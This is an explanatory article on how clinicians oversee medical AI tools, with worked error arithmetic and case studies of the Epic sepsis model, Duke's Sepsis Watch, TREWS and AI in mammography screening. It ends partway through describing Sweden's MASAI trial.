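# Clinicians as the human check on medical AI in development, use and regulation

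## What it means for a clinician to oversee an AI tool

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that analyses information about patients and produces something a health professional can act on, such as a marked-up scan, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a draft letter. The software makes mistakes, and hospitals, developers and lawmakers commonly respond by saying that a clinician will check its output. A clinician is any health professional who treats or assesses patients, such as a doctor, nurse or radiologist. American and European law both rely on that check. Researchers can measure whether it actually makes patients safer.

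Clinicians have to check different things depending on the AI tool. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinical AI into families for this reason. Image readers look for patterns in X-rays, skin photographs or pictures of the retina, and a radiologist can look at the same picture and form her own view. Risk alerts combine test results, vital signs and medical history into a score and warn staff when it rises. They are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. A nurse who receives an alert can examine the patient but cannot easily redo the calculation. Language models, trained on very large bodies of text, answer clinical questions, summarise records and write up consultations. Anyone checking a summary has to go back to the record to find what the summary left out.

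### Where clinicians enter

Clinicians shape an AI tool long before it is used on a ward. In the law-review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that people choose the question a system answers and the data it learns from. In medicine, many of those people are clinicians. They decide which conditions are worth predicting, and they label scans as showing a tumour or not. The model learns from those labels, including any mistakes. Clinicians also help test tools. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had blinded panels of physicians rate answers to 507 short patient cases from Kenya, some written by Kenyan clinicians and some by five language models. The panels scored accuracy, safety and whether each answer suited the local setting, which only someone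 familiar with that setting can judge.

Once a tool is in use, the clinician receives its output and either accepts or overrides it. In regulatory evaluation, some clinicians take part in reader studies, which compare their judgements on the same cases with and without the tool. Others advise regulators or give evidence to inquiries.

Most of the public debate is about oversight at the moment a tool is used. Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers focus on that moment because the person involved is easy to identify. They warn that this person can do only what the system allows; a doctor at the bedside, for example, cannot relabel the training data.

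### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

A human in the loop reviews each AI output before it takes effect. A common example is a radiologist who reads an AI-drafted report, corrects it and signs it. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They deliberately do not require that person to be competent in the role, so a doctor who approves every output without reading it is still in the loop.

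A human on the loop supervises an autonomous system by monitoring it or auditing samples of its work. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example from clinical trials, in which software processes reports of non-serious side effects on its own and passes the ones it cannot classify to a person.

A tool is autonomous when its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case, even if someone audits it later. For example, a camera in a family doctor's surgery might photograph the retina of a patient with diabetes. Software grades the picture for eye disease, and a referral goes out without an eye specialist having looked at it. Kandikatla and Radeljić use similar retinal screening to illustrate the opposite arrangement, in which a physician reviews the software's findings to remove false positives. Whether a tool is autonomous therefore depends at least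 as much on how a clinic uses it as on the tool itself.

People who work at different distances from the patient can also notice different problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The radiologist on duty can correct an individual result. A senior radiologist who audits past decisions, or a safety officer who watches for drift (a change in the model's performance over time), can spot a pattern that no single scan reveals, and developers can then retrain the model. According to *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of the harm that AI medical advice can cause, health systems are moving from reviewing every output towards auditing, because clinicians are scarce and nobody can sustain careful case-by-case review at the volume these systems produce.

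### Measuring the tool

A clinician reviewing an AI tool's output needs to know more than its overall accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. It flags 90 of the ill and misses 10. It clears 810 of the healthy and wrongly flags the other 90. The tool classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, but half of its 180 flags are false alarms, and a clinician who reviews only the flags will not see the 10 patients it missed. Adjusting the tool to catch more of those 10 would typically produce more false alarms, as Crootof and colleagues note of classifiers in general.

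Subgroup performance is a tool's accuracy measured separately for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age or ethnicity. The 90 ill people the imaginary tool found could be 76 out of 80 in one group and 14 out of 20 in another, a sensitivity of 95% for the larger group and 70% for the smaller. A doctor who sees patients one at a time has little chance of noticing this difference, so Gaube and colleagues treat fairness between groups as something for overseers to monitor across many decisions, over days or weeks.

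### Measuring the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the research definition in a discussion of hiring software. The definition separates omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow the machine's wrong advice.

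*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, tested software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert about an error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without any software, so having the software made them less watchful. Clinicians relied too much on computers before modern AI, too. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

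The aim of oversight is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Telling clinicians to be more suspicious would not achieve this, because they can also reject good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust it because it usually agrees with her. Surveys of whether clinicians trust AI are therefore weak evidence of whether they use it well.

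The experimental evidence on appropriate reliance is thin for medicine. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured it objectively, and 20 of them used novices. When studies tried to improve it, for instance by adding explanations, seven reported an improvement, five a deterioration and six no clear effect. Appropriate reliance is also awkward to measure. Researchers often count how much correct advice people follow and how much incorrect advice they ignore, but *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, objects that a person may follow correct advice because she had already reached the same answer. Researchers therefore need to record people's answers before showing them the advice.

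### What the reviewer is for

Catching errors is one of several reasons to have a person oversee a machine. Crootof and colleagues list nine, including protecting the dignity of the people affected and preserving jobs, and they complain that policymakers rarely state which one they want. Three of the nine matter most in a clinic, and the first, correction, takes more than one form.

The simplest form of oversight is correcting the tool's errors. Crootof and colleagues give a cautionary example from outside medicine, in which Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of the automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a human had reviewed. Human review was associated with a much lower error rate, but the rate was still appalling.

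Correction can also mean adapting sound advice to a particular patient. A system may estimate the risk of an operation correctly, on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor whose patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusion still has to revise that estimate, and a study that scored her against the software's textbook answer would record the revision as a mistake. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, for whom a clinician has to establish what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They think AI can help with the diagnosis and the options, but that the final decision needs someone who understands the patient's values.

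A clinician overseeing an AI tool may also have to give reasons for decisions. A patient whom a hospital turns down for a treatment may want to know why, if only to contest the decision, and a clinician can give a satisfying explanation where many models cannot. But if the clinician does not know how the model reached its result, the explanation is, in Crootof and colleagues' view, little more than a rationalisation after the fact.

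The remaining purpose of oversight is to have someone bear responsibility. Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be fair to hold a physician responsible for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without those, she becomes what others have called a "liability sponge". This is much the same as a "liability sink", a person who bears legal blame for a system's failure without the means to prevent it.

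In practice, oversight can serve one of these purposes without serving another. A doctor who has no time to look at a scan can still sign the report, and is then responsible for it without having corrected any errors. Price, the health-law scholar among the three, has argued that physicians often will not make medical AI better and has proposed relying on them less.

### When a check reduces error

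Error correction is the purpose that arithmetic can test. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and $r$ the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. Then

$$\text{combined error} = e(1-c) + (1-e)r$$

The term $e(1-c)$ is the AI error that the clinician doesn't correct, and $(1-e)r$ is the error that the clinician adds. The figures below are hypothetical. They are for a clinician who corrects half of the AI's errors ($c$ = 50%) and overrides one in twenty correct outputs ($r$ = 5%).

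| AI error rate | AI errors that remain | Errors the clinician adds | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 7.25% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.95% | 5.45% |

If an AI errs in 10% of cases, the clinician's check lowers the error rate only to 9.5%. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the same clinician raises the error rate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to change wrongly.

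Subtracting the combined error from $e$ leaves $ec - (1-e)r$, so the check breaks even when

$$ec = (1-e)r$$

and reduces error only when the left side is larger. For the clinician in the table the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 9.1%. Against an AI that errs in 5% of cases, a clinician who wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs would have to catch 95% of the errors just to do no harm.

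The formula treats $c$ as fixed, but it probably isn't. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. So $c$ may well fall as the tool improves and makes fewer errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out an irony in fields such as medical diagnosis, where developers build AI systems to overcome the imperfections of human experts and those same experts then oversee the systems.

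The formula compares the pair with the AI alone, so clinicians may still do better with the tool than without it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports on a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two did better alone, but people with AI beat people without it in 85% of the studies. Medical trials of language models have so far had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two in which doctors using a model did not automatically outperform the model alone. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians who reviewed a chatbot's consultations afterwards did not reliably improve its diagnoses, although they had no dedicated training for this. A hospital that can show an improvement over unaided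 doctors has therefore not yet shown that the doctors' review produced it.

The formula also weights all errors equally. The imaginary screening tool above was wrong about 100 people in 1,000, with 10 missed cases and 90 false alarms. Suppose the clinician corrects 50 of the false alarms and none of the missed cases, and all 45 of her wrong overrides dismiss people who are ill. Total errors fall from 100 to 95, as in the table, while missed cases rise from 10 to 55. This is an extreme case, but an evaluation that reported only total errors would show a small improvement.

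Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for documents such as invoices that also applies to medicine: review is worthwhile only if the reduction in error, multiplied by the loss an error causes, exceeds the cost of the review. With the 10% tool, the reduction is half a percentage point, so the loss from an error has to be more than 200 times the cost of a review. If a review takes two minutes, the loss has to outweigh a little under seven hours of a doctor's time. Many medical errors are worse than that, so even a small reduction can justify review. But however serious the errors are, review isn't justified if it adds errors that do as much harm as the ones it removes. In an emergency, the delay may also do harm.

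Errors that the clinician and the tool share are the hardest gap in oversight to repair. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals record what clinicians decide unaided, run the AI on the same cases, and sort the results by who was wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs in 80, only the model errs in 60, and both err in 15. If their errors were independent, both would err in about 7. Real clinicians and models could also err together more often than chance would predict, because some cases are simply hard and a model that learns from medical text may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors.

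Their example can be extended to a clinician who overrides the model every time she disagrees with it. She would correct 60 of its 75 errors, which looks like an excellent $c$ of 80%, but she would also spoil 80 correct outputs. Her error rate would be 9.5%, the same as if she worked unaided and higher than the model's 7.5%. Review can help only in the 140 cases where exactly one of them is wrong, and only if she can tell which one. Even if she always could, the 15 errors they share would remain, because nothing in those cases prompts a second look. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that such "false confirmation", where the AI's output matches a clinician's mistake, affects between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are.

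How a hospital arranges the work can increase the overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician did. The model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's, and would send disagreements to a second clinician who was not involved.

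## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites estimates of 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States, and a 4% rise in mortality with each hour that treatment is delayed. But the early signs, such as a fever, a fast pulse or mild confusion, also fit many lesser illnesses, and no single test can confirm or rule out sepsis.

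Many hospitals therefore run software that looks for sepsis in every patient's electronic record. A widely used example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Every 15 minutes it turns the latest contents of the record, such as vital signs and test results, into a score from 0 to 100. The first version was a logistic regression, which gives each item in the record $x_i$ a fixed weight $b_i$ and converts the weighted sum into a risk:

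$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n)}}$$

The hospital chooses a threshold for the sepsis score. When a patient's score crosses it, a nurse or doctor gets a message and decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. The alert doesn't change the patient's care unless the clinician acts on it, so the clinician is fully in the loop.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

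Hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used the records of 27,697 adults, covering 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, to compare the model's scores with what had happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

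The Epic model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Researchers usually measure this with the "area under the curve", the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

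At the threshold Michigan used for its alerts, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The table gives the totals and a daily rate over the 319 days of the study. Clinicians count as having missed a case if they did not give antibiotics in time.

| Hospitalisations | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,971 | 22 |
| Flagged, and the patient had sepsis | 843 | 2.6 |
| Flagged, and clinicians had missed the sepsis | 183 | 0.6 |
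| Not flagged, but the patient had sepsis | 1,709 | 5.4 |

The third row matters most for a tool meant to back up clinicians. Of the 843 cases the model caught, clinicians treated 660 in good time anyway. The remaining 183 were 7% of all sepsis cases in the hospital.

### Alert fatigue

Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis (the first row of the table divided by the second) and about 38 to find one whose sepsis clinicians had missed (the first row divided by the third).

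This is partly because sepsis is uncommon. If 7% of people were ill instead of 10%, the imaginary screening tool described earlier would be wrong in about six of every ten flags instead of five, but Michigan's alerts were wrong in seven of every eight.

The staff time alone might be worth spending. If each assessment took ten minutes, an invented but plausible figure, the hospital would spend a little over six hours for each missed case found. Habib (2021), in an editorial on the Michigan study, puts in-hospital mortality from sepsis at 12.5% to 15%, and six hours is not long to spend finding a patient at that risk of dying.

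But the sum holds only if the nurse assesses the thirty-eighth patient as carefully as the first. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when people receive many warnings, most of them false. A nurse who dismissed every Michigan alert unread would have been right 88% of the time, so she would learn from experience to do it. This is the reverse of automation bias, because the clinician ignores the tool even when it is right. The Michigan researchers warned of "a large burden of alert fatigue", but they inferred it from the number of alerts and did not measure how staff responded.

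### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Another problem with the first Epic model was that its inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who ordered them because she suspected an infection raised the patient's score, and then received an alert about something she already suspected.

Researchers at Michigan later found that when the model used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatments or medical tests, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024). Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues reported a similar result in two county emergency departments, where the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% over a six-hour window and a median lead time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

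A tool that relies on the orders doctors place when they already suspect sepsis will tend to miss the patients nobody suspects, even though the hospital installed it to find them.

### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company pointed to a study of 11,500 patients that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis. It also objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would likely produce more false alarms.

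The second objection is true, but it doesn't account for the model's poor performance. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have increased the share of sepsis cases missed, which was already two-thirds. The figure of 0.63 does not depend on a threshold.

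The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

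Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the fixed weights with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. It also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Hospitals can tune the model on their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported the largest outside test so far in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems after each had switched to the new version, and ran the old version silently alongside it. To compare the sites fairly, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

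| Health system | Area under the curve | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold. Staff would have to assess 4 to 8 patients per case, roughly half the 7 to 14 the old version required. The new version's area under the curve was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the clinicians' first antibiotic, blood lactate or culture order, so its scores do more than reflect what doctors already suspect. The lead times in the last column apply only to the cases it detected.

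The alerts still wear people down. A patient whose score stays high can trigger one alert after another, so finding a case in the next 12 hours takes 21 to 35 alerts. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, but Wong and colleagues point out that this reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

The same score also means different things at different hospitals. A hospital like Michigan that borrowed Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many more cases than Emory does. The model was weakest at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, which have sicker patients. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reported the same pattern for the first version. The new model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that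 hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a correct alert about a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would have been recorded as a false alarm. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which could make a false alarm look correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, which suggests that this second effect was small. Nobody can tell from these records how many patients with unrecognised sepsis the alert correctly flagged, and an independent check would be most valuable for those patients.

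### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made it work

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina planned how staff would use its sepsis alert as carefully as it designed the alert itself. Its engineers and clinicians built a deep-learning model called Sepsis Watch and introduced it in the emergency department in 2018. A nurse from the hospital's rapid-response team, which looks after deteriorating patients, watches a list of risk scores on a tablet. She reads the records of the high-risk patients and phones the emergency doctor about those who worry her. The doctor gets this call instead of an automatic message.

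This reduces the number of false alarms that reach the doctor. Suppose one in eight flagged patients has sepsis, and the nurse correctly sets aside five of the seven false alarms. The doctor then gets three calls, one of them about a real case, and each comes from a colleague who can answer questions. The nurse still has to review all the false alarms, but the nurse's job includes time for that.

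*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) studied how the arrangement worked from day to day. Nurses phoned doctors about patients the nurses had not examined, because of a score that neither could explain. This reversed the usual direction of authority, and the nurses had to work out when a busy doctor could take a call, what to look up beforehand and how to raise a concern without seeming to give an order. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because it closes the gap between a new tool and the place where people use it. A model's accuracy figures don't measure this work, and a hospital that bought the same software without the nurses would be getting something different. The study does not establish whether patients did better.

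*From Sentiment to Signal*, an article on AI in critical care, gives a similar account of an unnamed deep-learning sepsis platform. Most of the work went into training staff, agreeing on roles and winning over the people affected, rather than into the model. Clinicians came to trust the system because they had seen it be right, and explanations of the model contributed little to that trust. The main obstacles were communication gaps between professional groups.

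### TREWS and the value of a quick response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts a doctor or other prescriber to open each alert in the patient's record and confirm or dismiss it. Henry and colleagues (2022) reported in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Alert fatigue is evidently not inevitable, at least when clinicians confirm more than a third of alerts.

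In a companion paper, Adams and colleagues (2022) examined whether patients benefited. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. The system had flagged all of these patients before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and how they presented, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

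The comparison can't show how many lives the alert saves, because every patient in it had an alert. The patients differed in how their clinicians responded, and clinicians do not respond at random. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert quickly, and she would probably have treated the patient quickly without it.

Staffing could have the same effect. Suppose a hospital uses an alert that does nothing, and has 1,000 sepsis patients on quiet shifts and 1,000 on busy ones. On quiet shifts, 10% of patients die and clinicians confirm 80% of alerts in time. On busy shifts, 16% die because all care is slower, and clinicians confirm 30% of alerts in time. Among patients whose alerts were confirmed in time, 128 of 1,100 die, or 11.6%. Among the others, 132 of 900 die, or 14.7%. The useless alert appears to cut mortality by about three percentage points, close to what Adams and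 colleagues found. Their adjustment for severity of illness would not remove this difference, because it comes from how busy the shift is.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Clinicians may confirm alerts fastest when a patient is obviously very ill, which would make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is. The result is still encouraging, because treating sepsis early is known to help and a confirmed alert could plausibly lead to earlier treatment. But a better test is to randomly assign which patients' clinicians receive the alert. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) did this in an emergency department with a warning that went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner.

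### After the launch

At Duke, clinicians helped design the model and the job of the nurse who uses it. The first Epic model used records of clinicians' decisions, with their antibiotic orders among the inputs and their hospitals' billing codes defining the outcome. In each case a clinician also answers the alerts. Checking whether the tool still works a year later is a separate job, and it is much less clear who does it.

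In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026), a doctor who writes about medical AI, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent".

That goes further than the finding he describes. A team that writes up how it built a model may publish before there is any later supervision to report, or may not think a hospital committee worth mentioning. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how clinical staff take part in such projects, found that studies reported involvement selectively and often obscured how long it had continued. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 were a random sample and none of them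 had such a mechanism, that would be compatible with up to about 22% of all deployments having one.

Other evidence suggests that the gap is only partial. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, although most of those had no continuous check for drift. Such monitoring need not involve clinicians, and the published guidance does little to encourage their involvement. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision support and found none that suggested including health professionals in surveillance once a tool is on the market. Teams may well be leaving clinicians out of monitoring because nobody has asked them to include them.

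The history of the Epic model shows that clinicians can check medical AI. Doctors and nurses at the hospital using the tool co-wrote the 2021 study, which counted cases and found that the model missed two-thirds of them, a rate no one could have seen from a single bedside. But the study was a research project, and the hospital was not obliged to act on the result. Michigan kept using the first model for its alerts until it switched to the second in November 2024, more than three years after the study. Wong and colleagues explain that the four health systems could not test both versions silently side by side because they depended on the alerts for patient care. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

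## Radiologists and AI in breast screening

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every year or two to women who feel well, and recall them for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, if the images look suspicious. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening* reviewed screening populations in which 0.6% to 1.2% of women had cancer, so a radiologist reads roughly 80 to 160 examinations for each cancer.

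Many programmes guard against oversights by double reading. Two radiologists read every examination, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman. According to *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, a 2008 trial report, a second reader increased the number of cancers found by 4% to 14% in several studies. Double reading was by then standard in at least 12 European countries but uncommon in the United States. Double reading takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are in short supply in many countries.

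Radiologists miss some cancers even when two of them read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites retrospective studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, had already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. AI might help radiologists find these cancers.

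AI can replace one of the two readers or mark suspicious areas for a radiologist to look at again. It can also sort examinations by risk, so that two radiologists read the riskiest and one reads the rest, or nobody reads the lowest-risk ones. The arrangement determines what the radiologist can check. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, the radiologists did not see the AI's result unless a case went to the consensus meeting, so it could not sway their first reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that one radiologist plus AI in that study found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

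### Computer-aided detection

Software that marks mammograms is older than modern AI. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection in 1998, and it spread through American clinics while its effect on accuracy was still unclear, according to Fenton, Taplin and colleagues' *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (2007). It suited the American market because most practices could not afford double reading, whereas the software was widely available, according to Gromet, a radiologist quoted in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

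Fenton and his colleagues studied screening at 43 American sites from 1998 to 2002, during which time seven of the sites introduced computer-aided detection software. According to NEJM Clinician, the study included 222,135 women, 2,351 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. After the seven sites adopted the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means false alarms rose from about 98 to 128 for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, but the rate of cancer detection did not measurably change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*.

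In his own study, published a year later, Gromet found that a single reader who used the software had higher sensitivity and only slightly more recalls. But Lång and colleagues later concluded from several studies that the older software increased false positives and costs, and that its use in screening could not be justified. The radiologists in Fenton's study could ignore any mark they thought was wrong, but the extra biopsies suggest that they often did not.

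### Giving radiologists wrong suggestions

Records from clinics rarely show what a radiologist would have decided without the software. Experiments can give a better idea, because the experimenters control what the radiologist sees. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. The system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Every suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which were a training set, but 12 of the remaining 40 suggestions were wrong.

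The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists categorized correctly. The last column applies the formula for combined error from the first section to the set of 40, in which 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
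| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

A person who copied every suggestion from the system would have been wrong 30% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point. They corrected almost half of the wrong suggestions but also rejected nearly a fifth of the right ones. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the system when it suggested a more suspicious category than the correct one.

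Experience protected readers more in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers judged the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings, with or without the marks.

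The mammography result is hard to generalise to clinical practice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided score for comparison, and some of the 12 may have been difficult anyway. The radiologists also had to choose an exact category, whereas in screening they decide whether to recall the woman, and choosing the wrong category would not always change that decision. The system was wrong three times in ten, and no screening programme would keep using one with that error rate.

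The high error rate could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes might become suspicious and catch more of them than they would at work, where errors are rare. Or the 10 correct suggestions at the start may have led them to trust the system more than its accuracy warranted, and more than they would trust a real system that had not yet proved accurate.

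A newer experiment does compare readers' performance with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, the second time with a commercial AI tool. Forty of the cases were cancers, and the tool had missed 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47.

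False marks did much less damage. On 14 healthy cases where the tool had marked something, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores may have reassured the readers. In one published image, the tool had marked a normal mammogram in three places but scored the marks only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. Chen's team advises developers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark, but when the tool misses a cancer there is no mark for them to assess.

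Even so, the study was small and used an extreme set of cases. Two-thirds of the 60 cases were cancers, and the tool was wrong about 28 of the 60. Experimenters have to choose cases this way because, at the rates found in real screening, a set would need well over a thousand mammograms to include 14 cancers, and many times more to include 14 that the AI had missed.

### The MASAI trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI on women who had come for ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in the southwest of the country either to standard double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

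The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to study the images before switching on the marks. Examinations in about the top 1% carried an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

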